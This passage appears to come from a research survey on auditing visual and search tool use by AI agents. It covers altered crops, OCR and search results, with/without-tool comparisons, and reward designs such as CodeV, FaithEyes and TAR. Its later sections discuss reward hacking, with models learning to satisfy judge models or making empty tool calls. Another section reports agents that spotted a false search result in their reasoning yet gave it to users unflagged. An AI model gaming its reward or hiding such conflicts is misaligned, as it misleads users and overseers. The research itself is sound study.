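When its crops were replaced with black images, Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered 84.3% of the V\* questions correctly, but on VisualNeedle it fell below its score without tools. The model thus relied heavily on crops when the photo alone was not enough, and the low reliance measured on V\* is partly due to the benchmark itself. Tools did not improve DeepEyes's score even on the harder VisualNeedle questions, where it scored 9.0% without them and 7.7% with them. This fits the view that it makes poor use of its crops.

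Replacing crops can also be used to test closed models, because it only requires control over the tool. Chen and colleagues did this with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. VEG requires the probabilities of the answer options, which Wang and colleagues could not get from OpenAI's closed models. Neither study includes GPT-6, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable.

VisualNeedle also shows a problem with random crops. GPT-5.4 scored 23.7% with them, well above its 14.3% without tools, apparently because some of the crops contained the target. When software excluded the target from the random crops, the score fell to 10.3%. Wang and colleagues' random crops could also include the target by chance, which would make VEG too low.

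An agent can rely on a crop and still misread it. GPT-5.4 obtained a crop containing the whole target in 77% of its runs on VisualNeedle but answered only 31% of the questions correctly.

For a single run, an auditor could blur the plaque in both the agent's copy of the photo and the crop. If the answer changes only when both are blurred, the agent needed the inscription but could get it from either picture. Yuan and colleagues recommended the same approach for facts that appear several times in a document.

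### Altered OCR text

Crop-and-zoom is the only tool in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*. Wang and colleagues propose, but did not try, replacing the text an OCR tool returns with text from another region of the picture or with an empty result. In the bridge run, the replacement text could be the name of the shop across the road.

Both replacements remove evidence, so they test whether the agent can answer without the inscription. A plausible misreading, such as 1849 for 1839, contradicts the evidence and tests whether the agent follows the tool over its own view of the photo. This test also gives a clearer result, because an agent that follows the tool should give a particular wrong answer. If the answer changes from 38 to 48, the altered year is almost certainly the reason. If it changes after an empty result, the missing text may just have disrupted the agent's reasoning.

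The timing of the change also matters. If an auditor changes the year in the OCR result only after the calculator has returned 38, the agent would probably still answer 38, even though the OCR result supplied one of the two numbers in the subtraction. To measure the full effect, the auditor has to rerun every later step. A changed name would then lead to a different search, and perhaps to a different engineer's date of birth.

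The closest completed experiment is in *ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026). It showed a vision-language agent photos that definitely contained a given object and inserted a text report that an object detector had or had not found it. The agent's average probability that the object was visible was 0.993 after a true report and 0.142 after a false one. Instructing the agent to distrust reports that conflicted with the picture raised the average after a false report only to 0.461.

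The agent still had the photo, but a line of text influenced its answer more. This effect was much larger than that of random crops on DeepEyes, but the two tests used different models and different kinds of change. A random crop usually contains nothing about the answer, whereas the false report contained a claim that the object was absent. An OCR result with a wrong date is more like the false report, so it might have a large effect even on an agent that can read the plaque.

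Liu and colleagues also studied 15,782 real calls to six tools, including OCR, by asking a Qwen3-VL-30B agent for its best answer immediately before and after each call. The answer changed from wrong to right in 11.8% of cases and from right to wrong in 9.9%. Its correctness didn't change in the remaining 78.3%. These figures can't separate the effect of the tool's result from the effect of making the call, because the researchers didn't replace the results. They also miss any result that becomes useful only several steps later.

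In a smaller sample, the agent received a wrong tool result after a correct answer 309 times, and it then switched to a wrong answer in 43 of those cases (13.9%). This rate is a rough estimate because a model labelled the tool results as right or wrong, and two rounds of labelling disagreed on 35% of the items.

*Trace-Level Analysis of Information Contamination in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes alterations that resemble OCR errors more closely. It changes text and table values after a tool extracts them from a file, and shrinks then enlarges images to cause misreadings. Another condition leaves the text unchanged but shifts its page reference by one. An agent that relies only on the words should give the same answer after that shift, though its citation would be wrong.

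### Altered search results

A fact often appears in several search results, so changing it on one page may leave the correct value on the others. To test the birth date in the bridge run, an auditor would have to change 1801 in every search result that contains it, including results from later searches.

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) corrupts search results in three ways, all on questions without pictures. It returns irrelevant passages, restricts the search to related pages that lack the answer, or forces only the first search onto such a page and lets later searches work normally. In the bridge run, the third method would make the first search return Venn's uncle, but a second search could find the right man. This method tests whether an agent can recover from a bad result, which is impossible when every result is wrong.

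*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested fourteen models on 418 factual questions with live web search. Another model rewrote the search results so that a false value fitted naturally into the text. When the false value was plausible, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one, it appeared in the final answer 68.0% of the time. An invented name or implausible number appeared 36.9% of the time, and an unrelated value, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, appeared 12.6% of the time.

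Many of the questions were about facts that change, so the agents often had good reason to trust the search. It is more worrying that models adopted the plausible false value 56.4% of the time even on questions that the same model had answered correctly without tools in at least two of three attempts. For example, all 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading altered results. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted about half of the plausible false values overall, and between 33.3% and 40.0% on questions they could answer without tools.

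False results also affect calculations. Yang and colleagues gave six models tasks that combined a fact from one tool with a sum from another, much like the last two steps of the bridge run. Accuracy was over 98% when the results were correct and between 20% and 26% when both were false. *When Tools Lie* (2026) tested mathematical agents and found that plausible false results reduced the accuracy of Anthropic's Haiku from 100% to 72.4% and Sonnet's from 100% to 81.5%, though each figure comes from about 30 trials.

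None of these search experiments involved pictures, so they can't show what an agent does when a web page contradicts a photo. They are more relevant to Venn's date of birth, which the agent can't check against the photo.

The opposite intervention is to supply good evidence. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) puts the correct page at the top of the first search results in one condition and gives the agent a relevant passage at the start in others. If an agent answers correctly with the passage but not with the page at the top of its results, it may never have opened the page. The conditions also differ in when and how the agent receives the text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of opening the page.

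Checking a model's reasoning for doubts is a poor substitute for these tests. Yang and colleagues found that some agents questioned a false result in their reasoning, and sometimes wrote down the correct value, but still gave the user the false one and rarely mentioned the conflict. An auditor who read only the reasoning could easily conclude that such an agent had rejected the result.

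## Testing whether the tools were needed

A tool was unnecessary if the model could have answered correctly without it, even if the answer relied on the tool's result.

Suppose the model in the bridge run learned in training that R. Venn was born on 2 March 1801. It searches anyway, reads the same date in O3 and subtracts. If an auditor changes 1801 to 1811 in O3, the answer changes from 38 to 28, so the answer depends on the search result. If the auditor removes the search tool instead, the model recalls the date and still answers 38, so the search was unnecessary. Conversely, a model that doesn't know Venn's dates needs the search but might ignore the correct result and guess 45.

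A needed tool isn't always useful. A model that can't give Venn's date of birth unaided needs a search, but the search won't help if no web page gives the date. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) measures need and usefulness separately, and finds that tool calls can lower accuracy on questions a model already answers well.

Whether a tool is needed also depends on the model, and one run without tools may not settle it. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, had four small text-only models answer each question ten times without tools. They counted a tool as unnecessary only if all ten answers were correct. This rule is strict, since a model that is right 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of ten correct answers in a row. By this standard, the models wrongly called or failed to call a calculator on 26.5% to 54.0% of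 arithmetic problems. Qwen3-8B's errors were mostly unnecessary calls, while Llama-3.2-3B mostly failed to call the calculator when it was needed.

### Two agents with and without their tools

*With Tools or Because of Tools?*, from June 2026, applies this kind of test to two visual agents, Thyme and DeepEyesV2. Both write Python code that can crop an image, measure something or do a calculation, and software runs the code and returns the result. The researchers used 15 test sets with about 28,000 questions on photographs, text reading, charts and mathematics. They compared each agent with two alternatives:

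- **The same agent without tools.** A prompt forbids code and tells the agent to reason in text.
- **A text-only reasoner.** This model sees the picture but has never seen an example of a tool call. The researchers trained it from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on part of DeepEyesV2's training data, after another model had rewritten the reasoning to remove the calls.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on six of the test sets.

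| Test set | DeepEyesV2, tools | DeepEyesV2, no tools | Thyme, tools | Thyme, no tools | Text-only reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* (photographs) | 82.2 | 80.6 | 82.7 | 83.8 | 83.2 |
| TreeBench (photographs) | 41.5 | 33.1 | 38.8 | 37.5 | 42.2 |
| OCRBench (text) | 81.4 | 86.6 | 86.5 | 87.5 | 88.8 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 88.1 | 83.3 | 87.7 | 87.2 | 83.4 |
| MathVerse (mathematics) | 52.2 | 48.6 | 47.3 | 41.6 | 51.6 |
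| WeMath (mathematics) | 37.8 | 43.1 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 46.3 |

Tools helped on some sets and hurt on others. In one run, an agent had to identify a glove's material, but its code only displayed the original picture again. The text-only reasoner answered correctly without that step.

### The overlap of solved problems

Tools could help an agent solve different problems without raising its overall score. The researchers therefore checked whether at least one of the two alternatives also solved each problem that an agent had solved with tools. The overlap was 93.2% for DeepEyesV2 and 96.0% for Thyme. It was lowest on MathVision, a hard mathematics set, where 25.7% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 had solved with tools were solved by neither alternative.

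These figures give the tool-free side two chances at each problem. If each agent is compared only with itself without tools, the paper's counts imply an overlap of about 85% for DeepEyesV2 and 91% for Thyme. Easy problems also raise the overlap. If two unrelated models each solved 85% of the problems, each would on average solve 85% of those the other solved.

Thyme's 96.0% figure has a bigger problem, because Thyme called a tool on only 804 of about 28,000 questions. The figure therefore mostly describes runs in which Thyme had tools but didn't use them. It solved roughly 1,460 problems that its tool-free version missed, but only about 36 of those solutions involved a tool call. The other differences must come from the prompt or chance. Some of DeepEyesV2's apparent gains probably have the same causes, although it called a tool on almost every question.

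### The four outcomes of a call

The researchers also compared results on just the questions where the agent called a tool. There are four possible outcomes:

| With the tool | Without the tool | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 52.3% | 71.3% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 29.0% | 20.3% |
| Right (a correction) | Wrong | 9.3% | 4.5% |
| Wrong (an induced error) | Right | 9.4% | 4.0% |

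In the bridge example, a correction would mean the model gives the wrong age for Venn on its own but the right one after a search. An induced error would mean it gives the right age on its own but a wrong one after the search returns text about a different Venn.

Corrections and induced errors almost cancel out. DeepEyesV2 had about 2,600 of each, so its accuracy was about 62% with or without tools. If it had used its tools only when they helped, it would have reached 71%. That figure is too high because a model's answers vary between runs even when nothing else changes, so some of the "corrections" are second attempts that were right by chance.

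The balance between helpful and harmful tool calls also varied by test set. DeepEyesV2's tool calls corrected 8.8% of answers on ChartQA and made 3.8% wrong that had been right, but on the two text-reading sets combined they corrected 3.7% and made 6.2% wrong.

### The call without its result, and the result without its call

To find out which part of a tool call matters, the researchers edited finished runs and had the agent answer again. One version kept the call, including its code, but replaced the result with an empty placeholder, while the other kept the result but removed the call. The table shows how often DeepEyesV2's answers in each version agreed with its normal runs. Two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong.

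| Questions | No tools | Result only | Call only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 82.9% | 82.8% | 90.0% |
| Text reading | 90.7% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| Charts | 83.3% | 85.8% | 90.8% |
| Mathematics | 76.8% | 77.7% | 82.9% |

DeepEyesV2's behavior was closest to normal when it kept the tool call but not the result. On ChartQA, it scored 87.1% with only the call, close to its normal 88.1%, but 80.2% with only the result. Most of its advantage on charts therefore seems to come from writing the code.

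Thyme's answers matched those from its normal runs slightly more often when it kept only the result, but this comparison is weak. On the chart questions, Thyme made a call in only 16 of about 7,500 runs, so the edits could hardly have changed anything. Yet the answers matched only about 96% of the time, which suggests that regenerating an answer changes roughly 4% of outcomes by itself.

A tool call can contain useful information even without its result. If the calculator call in the bridge run keeps "1839 − 1801" but loses the result, 38, the model can do the subtraction itself. A search query for Venn's date of birth doesn't contain the date, so the finding probably wouldn't hold for search.

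*Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels* (2026) trained models to call image tools but gave them a short text placeholder instead of the returned picture. These models matched or beat models that received the pictures. The paper argues that most of the benefit of a tool call comes from writing down what to look for and where.

### Real contributions to problems the agent could already solve

A judge model, Qwen3-VL-30B, labelled the tool's role in each run that included a tool call. It used the label "genuine contribution" only if the tool's result was new, correct and properly used. The researchers checked 40% of the labels by hand and reported broad agreement but gave no agreement rate.

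Of the problems where tools genuinely contributed, the same agent without tools had already solved 59.7% for DeepEyesV2 and 79.4% for Thyme. The tool results may well have mattered in those runs, as the search did for the model that already knew Venn's birthday, but the agent could also reach the answer without them.

The labels also show why many calls achieved nothing. On text-reading questions, 63.6% of DeepEyesV2's calls only confirmed what the model had already inferred. On photographs, 63.7% failed or contributed nothing.

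### A second measurement, taken during training

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, followed two models as they learned to use crop-and-zoom. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had no previous training with the tool, but Qwen3-VL-8B did. The researchers tested both models at regular intervals, with and without the tool, on six sets of questions about fine visual detail. They split the improvement as follows:

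change in accuracy with the tool = change without the tool + change in the gap between the two

| Model | Without the tool, before and after training | With the tool, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.4% → 63.4% | 41.9% → 65.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 53.0% → 69.3% | 61.2% → 74.2% |

Both models improved by at least 15 points without the tool. For Qwen2.5-VL, the tool went from lowering the score by about 6 points to raising it by 2. For Qwen3-VL, its benefit shrank from about 8 points to 5.

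Ma and colleagues put the tool's share of the total change at 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL. These figures measure the size of the changes over all of training, not their direction. The tool's advantage was falling for Qwen3-VL, so the 0.22 doesn't mean that better tool use produced 22% of the model's improvement.

Training mainly made tool calls less harmful. When Qwen2.5-VL called the tool on questions it could answer alone, its error rate fell from 39.8% to 4.4% during training. On questions it couldn't answer alone, its success rate with the tool rose only from 9.7% to 13.2%. The questions it still couldn't answer alone were harder by then, which may have hidden some progress.

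The researchers also trained both models on the same questions without the tool. At the end of training, these versions scored within one point of the versions trained with the tool when all were tested without it. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) similarly reports that an agent that never had tools reached 58.1%, about one point below an agent that used them early in training and then stopped.

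A small gain can also mean that an agent is missing chances to use a tool. Ma and colleagues examined 100 questions that Qwen2.5-VL got wrong both before and after training, and on which it had not called the tool. They judged that it should have called the tool on 82 of them.

### The instructions for the run without tools

How researchers turn off the tools can change the result. In another test by Ma and colleagues, the prompt described the crop tool but the model couldn't use it. Qwen3-VL scored 40.0%, compared with 53.0% when the prompt didn't mention the tool. Using 40.0% as the baseline would make the tool appear to add 21 points instead of 8.

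Two measurements of Thyme show how much this matters. Wang and colleagues, whose study introduced Visual Evidence Gain, also ran Thyme with and without tools:

| Test set | Wang and colleagues, tools | Wang and colleagues, no tools | *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, tools | *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, no tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V\* | 83.2% | 80.2% | 82.7% | 83.8% |
| HR-Bench 4K | 78.3% | 74.7% | 77.0% | 78.5% |
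| HR-Bench 8K | 73.0% | 68.2% | 72.5% | 72.3% |

The two studies' scores with tools differ by at most 1.3 points, but their scores without tools differ by about four. Tools therefore appear to help on all three sets in one study and on almost none in the other. The most likely reason is that the studies used different prompts, since Thyme rarely called a tool on these questions.

### Whether tools add little

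The agents in these studies solved mostly the same problems without tools as with them, and their tool calls spoiled about as many answers as they corrected. These results support the general conclusion that tools add little to visual agents only if the questions, agents and tools studied are typical of those that people care about.

Questions in benchmarks such as V\*, OCRBench and ChartQA are a poor test of whether tools are needed, because a model can answer most of them from the original image. Scores without tools were above 80% on all three. On VisualNeedle, where the key details were too small to see in the original image, cropping more than tripled Gemini 3.1 Pro's score.

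The agents have only about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models may use tools better. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, nearly doubled its accuracy with tools on Agentic-MME, although the choice of questions exaggerated that gain. But larger models can also read and remember more without tools, so it isn't clear that they would need them more often. Size alone can't explain the results, because some agents of the same size gain a lot from search.

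The lack of search is the most serious limitation. Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report that DeepEyesV2, which can search the web, scored 63.7% on MMSearch, where questions often need outside facts. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* didn't include MMSearch or any other search benchmark. Ma and colleagues studied only cropping.

### Questions that need outside facts

Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ModalSearcher*, tested several models on five sets of questions that combine pictures with outside knowledge. These are the average scores:

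| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.5% | 55.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.8% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 28.3% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.8% | 40.7% |

They also trained an 8-billion-parameter search agent, ModalSearcher, which averaged 49.4% on four search benchmarks with its tools and 14.4% without them. The overlap between the problems it solved with tools and those it solved without them is therefore far below 85%. Even if it solved with tools every problem it solved without them, the overlap would be only 29% (14.4 / 49.4), with each benchmark given equal weight.

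Some questions are nearly impossible without tools. *WeAgent-MMSearch* reports that Kimi K2.6 scored about 2% without tools and about 20% with them on VisTarget-Bench, where the answer depends on a picture the agent has to find. So at least nine in ten of its correct answers there needed tools.

These results fit with the others because a model that gets better at reading pictures needs fewer crops, whereas a search can return a fact that is in neither the photo nor the model's memory. With training, Ma and colleagues' models gained 15 or 16 points without the crop tool, but ModalSearcher without tools was only 0.4 points better than the model it started from (14.0%). Training had made ModalSearcher better at finding and using outside information but had added little of that information to the model itself.

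The same contrast appears when the model and toolkit are fixed. In OpenVLHarness, tools helped GPT-6 Astra far more on MMSearch-Plus than on V\*. In *AgentVista*, most of Gemini 3 Pro's gain came from search.

Some questions in search benchmarks can be answered without search. GPT-5 scored 48.6% on BrowseComp-VL without tools and 49.1% with them, but tools raised its MMSearch score from 35.1% to 65.7%. Hong and colleagues found only moderate gains on RealX-Bench, their set of everyday questions that combine perception, search and reasoning. Text and image search together raised GPT-4o's score there from 32.3% to 38.7%.

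One kind of search can also replace another. When Yin and colleagues removed ModalSearcher's ability to find pictures from a written query, it lost only 1.6 points on MMSearch, where text search usually sufficed, but 9.2 on VisBrowse. *VisBrowse-Bench* (2026), which introduced the latter test, found that text search alone gave most models only a limited improvement because the necessary evidence was in pictures. An auditor who removes one tool at a time could therefore conclude that two interchangeable tools are both unnecessary, even though the agent needs one of them.

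## Using audit results to train agents

Many of the tool calls in these experiments contributed nothing to the answer. One suspected cause is reinforcement learning, in which the reward usually depends mainly on whether the final answer is correct. Suppose training samples four runs on the bridge question, two of which are correct, and gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Each run's advantage is its reward minus the group's average of 0.5.

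| Run | What the agent did | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Cropped the plaque and read it | 38 | 1 | +0.5 |
| B | Cropped a shop sign, then read the plaque in the original photo | 38 | 1 | +0.5 |
| C | Cropped the plaque and read it, but found the wrong R. Venn | 44 | 0 | −0.5 |
| D | Cropped a shop sign and guessed | 45 | 0 | −0.5 |

Training encourages B's useless crop as much as A's good one, and discourages C's good crop as much as D's bad one. *TAPO* (2026), which presents a method for training search agents, explains that this credit problem arises because GRPO applies a run's advantage to everything the model wrote in that run. In more than half of the failed runs that *TAPO* examined, training penalised useful calls in a way that a better method could correct.

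Sampling more runs helps, because good calls lead to correct answers more often than bad ones do. But the reward favours a call only as much as the call improves the chance of a correct answer. Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *From Reward Engineering to Data-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Effective Agentic Visual Tool Use*, write this as:

value of calling = P(correct | call) − P(correct | no call)

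Both probabilities start from the same point in a run. If the model can already read the plaque in the original photo, both might be 95%, and on average the reward would then neither encourage nor discourage the crop.

### Whether the reward causes empty calls

Wang, Peng and colleagues, who sorted runs into groups by replacing crops, suspect that rewarding only final answers causes the faults they found. A run that used its crops and one that ignored them get the same reward if both answers are right, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to use its crops. It also doesn't penalize redundant or harmful calls in a correct run. They found the same faults in models with different designs, training data and tool interfaces, and this kind of training is a plausible common factor.

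DeepEyes made the clearest empty tool calls, but its reward did not depend only on the answer. *FaithEyes* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reward also included a bonus for any run with both a correct answer and a tool call. Thyme had no reward for tool use, and it rarely calls a tool. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that a model rewarded only for accuracy drifted towards answering in text without tools. Rewarding only the answer may lead to too few tool calls, while adding a bonus for calls may lead to empty ones.

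Wang, Peng and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis and leave testing it to future work. They suggest training matched models from the same starting point on the same data, changing only the reward, and then replacing the crops to see which models' answers change.

### CodeV and the object in the crop

CodeV, from November 2025, adds a reward for crops that show something relevant. The model writes Python code to crop or otherwise edit the picture, and a judge model scores each result. The judge receives the question and the new image, but not the model's code or reasoning. The reward for a run is:

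R = a × accuracy + b × average score of the tool results

The weight b is smaller than a, so the answer matters more. According to the published instructions, an image scores 1 if it clearly contains at least one object mentioned in the question, 0.5 for a partial match and 0.25 for no match. An irrelevant crop may therefore score slightly higher than no crop. Obvious misuse, such as invalid coordinates, gets a negative score. Without such misuse, the tool score stays close to zero on tasks that don't need a visual search.

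This rewards step correctness, specifically whether the call returned the evidence. It doesn't test whether the model then used that evidence.

Hou and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B by imitation on 333,000 examples from Thyme's training data. For reinforcement learning, they combined two public collections and removed questions that need outside knowledge or that the original model almost always answered correctly. They sampled eight runs per question during training and used Qwen2.5-VL-32B as the judge.

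Under their measure, a run's tool use is faithful if GPT-4o judges that at least one crop contains an object or region the question asks about. On V\*, 57% of DeepEyes' correct answers and 43% of Pixel Reasoner's came from such runs. The table instead shows runs that were both faithful and correct as a share of all questions.

| Model | V\*, correct | V\*, correct and faithful | HR-Bench 4K, correct | HR-Bench 4K, correct and faithful | HR-Bench 8K, correct | HR-Bench 8K, correct and faithful |
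|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 84.8% | 49.7% | 73.1% | 24.7% | 69.1% | 6.7% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 79.6% | 34.1% | 70.1% | 20.1% | 68.5% | 7.6% |
| Thyme | 82.7% | 7.0% | 76.8% | 1.0% | 71.2% | 1.2% |
| CodeV | 84.8% | 68.0% | 76.1% | 33.5% | 71.3% | 13.3% |

CodeV produced more good crops than DeepEyes on V\* but got the same number of answers right. On the largest pictures, fewer than one in five of CodeV's correct answers came with a good crop.

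Hou and colleagues also trained a version from the same imitation model with a reward for accuracy alone. It averaged 51.2 on reasoning tests and 67.5 on perception tests, compared with 54.2 and 69.7 for CodeV. CodeV's averages were 52.4 and 68.7 with GPT-5-nano as the judge, so roughly half of the gain depended on the choice of judge. This comparison is close to the missing experiment, but the hypothesis is about faithfulness, and there are no faithfulness figures for the accuracy-only version.

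### FaithEyes and the second opinion

FaithEyes, from July 2026, also judges the images that tools produce during a run, which its paper calls process images. Its judge is a second agent, but the two agents are the same model with different instructions. The procedure is as follows:

1. The main agent writes code that produces an image.
2. The second agent receives the question and the image, decides whether the image is helpful, and gives a short reason.
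3. If the image is helpful, the main agent receives it along with the verdict. Otherwise, software discards the image and passes on only the verdict.
4. The main agent tries again, goes back to the original picture or answers.

The same verdicts determine the tool reward:

tool reward = 1 − (failed calls + unhelpful calls) / all calls

A run with one helpful crop scores 1, and a run with one helpful and one unhelpful crop scores 0.5. Training multiplies this score by 0.2 and adds the result to the accuracy reward, which is 0 or 1. It also deducts 0.2 if the run is badly formatted and another 0.2 if the answer doesn't follow from the reasoning.

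Like CodeV, FaithEyes rewards step correctness, but its test is stricter. If the agent crops an arch of the bridge and leaves out the plaque, the crop would get full marks under CodeV's published instructions because the question mentions the bridge. FaithEyes should rate the crop unhelpful because the inscription is missing. This is closer to testing support, but FaithEyes's second agent never receives the final answer, so it can't check whether the image supports a particular claim.

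Wang, Xing and colleagues adapted 457,000 imitation examples from Thyme's data. If a run had one call, they labelled it helpful. If it had two, they labelled the first unhelpful and the second helpful. A larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then wrote reasons to fit these labels. They told it to criticise the cropping if an "unhelpful" image did contain the target, so some of the reasons the judge learned from may be rationalisations. For reinforcement learning, they used about 50,000 questions from the same two sources as their baselines, with 12 runs per question.

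The 7-billion-parameter FaithEyes model scored 87.4% on V\*, 77.8% on HR-Bench 4K and 72.9% on HR-Bench 8K. These scores were 1.6 to 2.6 points higher than CodeV's. FaithEyes scored lower than CodeV on MathVision, where training also lowered a newer 8-billion-parameter model's score from 53.9% to 46.1%.

FaithEyes used 14% to 19% fewer tokens than DeepEyes. The paper also reports savings of up to 54% against CodeV, but by its count CodeV made about three calls per question on the two HR-Bench sets. Hou and colleagues found that CodeV made three or more calls in at most 1% of runs, so the set-ups probably differed.

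The most useful results come from removing parts of the method. The last three columns of the table below give the share of correct runs with process images where at least one of those images was helpful. These figures include images that FaithEyes would normally discard.

| Version | Perception accuracy | Reasoning accuracy | Helpful image, V\* | Helpful image, HR-Bench 4K | Helpful image, HR-Bench 8K |
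|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithEyes | 79.4% | 51.3% | 86.7% | 76.2% | 53.1% |
| Main agent gets no verdicts | 77.8% | 49.5% | 78.8% | 57.0% | 15.7% |
| Reward ignores helpfulness | 78.1% | 50.2% | 75.5% | 40.8% | 9.8% |
| Neither | 76.1% | 48.4% | 72.2% | 33.5% | 4.6% |

Removing helpfulness from the reward cut the share of runs with a helpful image on HR-Bench 8K from 53.1% to 9.8%, but perception accuracy fell by only 1.3 points. This is strong evidence that the reward affects crop quality. It isn't quite the missing experiment, because the reduced reward apparently kept a flat bonus for calling tools, and nobody replaced the crops to test whether the agent relied on them.

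Wang, Xing and colleagues also tried giving the tool reward only when the answer was correct, much as TRACER does with its citation reward. At times about 18% of tool calls failed, and the model eventually made almost no calls. The researchers suggest that on hard questions a good call could go unrewarded, so the model had no incentive to keep its code working.

### Tool-Attributed Regularization and the searches an answer didn't need

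Li (2026), in *TAR*, introduced Tool-Attributed Regularization on 30 November 2026 to reduce unnecessary searches. Charging the agent for every search lowers the number, but it penalises a search that supplied the answer as much as one that added nothing. TAR sets the penalty in three steps:

1. The agent completes a run and gives its response.
2. The same model computes how likely that response is given the question and picture, first with the run's intermediate steps and then without them. The comparison gives a Tool Credit Score, which has fixed upper and lower limits.
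3. If the answer is correct but the score is low, training penalises the search. Wrong answers get no additional penalty.

For the bridge run, the search's reward depends on how P(Y | I, Q, calls and results) compares with P(Y | I, Q). The search keeps its full reward if the model gives its response a probability of 95% with the calls and results and 2% without them, but loses some if the probabilities are 95% and 90%.

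This score measures how much the response relies on the steps, although Li calls it a measure of how strongly they support the response. A page about the wrong Venn could make a wrong age much more likely, and the response would then rely on the page without being properly supported by it. The score is also relevant to whether the steps were necessary, because if the response is likely without them, the model could probably have given it anyway.

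Li trained Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and tested them on SimpleVQA, DynVQA and MMSearch. Ordinary GRPO produced search rates above 95%. TAR lowered them to between 76% and 79% while keeping average accuracy within 0.5% of ordinary GRPO's, so most of the searches it eliminated were probably unnecessary. TAR's average accuracy was also 1.94% to 13.60% higher than that of existing methods that penalize searches.

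The score can credit the wrong step if the intermediate steps include the model's own reasoning. Suppose a search returns nothing and the model writes "Venn was probably 38" before it answers. That sentence makes the response more likely, so the empty search could get the credit. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem in text-only search by scoring only the retrieved documents, based on how much they raise the likelihood of the reference answer.

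### A correct search with two different rewards

In the earlier example, the model already knows Venn's date of birth but searches anyway, finds a page with the date and correctly answers 38. CodeV has no search tool, but its general test, whether a tool result provides useful evidence for the question, is easy to apply here. The search would get full marks because the page gives the date of birth. TAR would penalise it because the model would probably have answered 38 without searching.

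Both verdicts are right, because the step was correct but unnecessary. The better reward depends on what the developer wants. An agent that skips the search is faster, but its record contains no source for Venn's date of birth, so a reader who doesn't know the date has to trust the model's memory. Rewarding fewer searches can therefore make answers harder to check even when accuracy stays the same.

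### Learning to satisfy the judge

The main objection to these rewards is that a model trained against a judge may learn what the judge accepts rather than how to use tools well. CodeV's judge accepts any crop that clearly shows a relevant object, so the model could learn to produce such crops and then answer without using them.

In the FaithEyes experiments, when Wang, Xing and colleagues raised the weight of the tool reward above 0.2, accuracy fell, especially on reasoning tasks, while the share of runs with helpful images hardly rose. They conclude that the model was sacrificing correct answers to make calls that the judge scored highly. When Hou and colleagues tried reinforcement learning without the imitation stage, the model either exploited an easy tool reward or, once they added penalties, stopped writing code. Cui and colleagues warn that rewarding calls for their estimated benefit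 can push a model towards calling tools almost always or almost never.

The evaluations are also not fully independent of training. CodeV's faithfulness test prompts GPT-4o with almost the same question used for the training judge. FaithEyes used new instructions for its final evaluation, but the evaluator was Qwen3-VL-235B, which had also written the reasons in FaithEyes's training data. Because FaithEyes judges itself during reinforcement learning, its judgments could become more lenient as the model changes. The higher scores from the outside evaluator suggest that leniency doesn't explain the whole improvement.

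TAR uses no outside judge, but a model might still learn to inflate its TAR score. For example, it could copy a page title into its response, which would make that response unlikely without the search. It is not known whether this happens in practice.

One response is to limit what the model can exploit. CodeV and FaithEyes hide the model's reasoning from the judge, so that it can't persuade the judge to accept a bad crop. They also give the reward for the answer more weight than the reward for tool use, and they average the tool reward over calls, so making more calls doesn't in itself raise it. However, averaging penalises exploration. In FaithEyes, an agent that misses the plaque with its first crop and finds it with the second gets half the tool reward of one that finds it immediately.

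A better reply is to test the trained model without a judge. Hou and colleagues replaced every tool image on V\* with a random crop that didn't overlap the original, and counted how often each model's behaviour changed:

| Model | Reasoning changed | Later tool use changed | Final answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeV | 82.7% | 44.5% | 8.9% |
| DeepEyes | 5.2% | 0.5% | 5.2% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 28.3% | 6.3% | 1.0% |

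CodeV reacted to the wrong replacement images far more than the others did, although its training included no such replacements. This suggests that it learned more than how to satisfy the judge. The evidence about its answers is weaker because CodeV and DeepEyes differ by only about seven questions. But most V\* questions don't need a crop, so the same test on VisualNeedle would be more informative.

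FaithEyes has no comparable test. Wang, Xing and colleagues did find that its verdicts shifted the model's attention towards helpful images, but they warn that this doesn't show the answer depends strongly on those images.

### Choosing the questions instead of rewarding the calls

Cui and colleagues avoid the objection by using no tool reward. Their method, AOVO (November 2026), rewards only correct answers but changes which questions the model trains on. From the same point in a run, the model continues four times with a tool's result and four times without it. If the result raises the success rate by at least 50 percentage points, the question counts as "repairable". For example, the model might answer the bridge question correctly in one of four attempts without the OCR result and in all four with it, a rise of 75 points.

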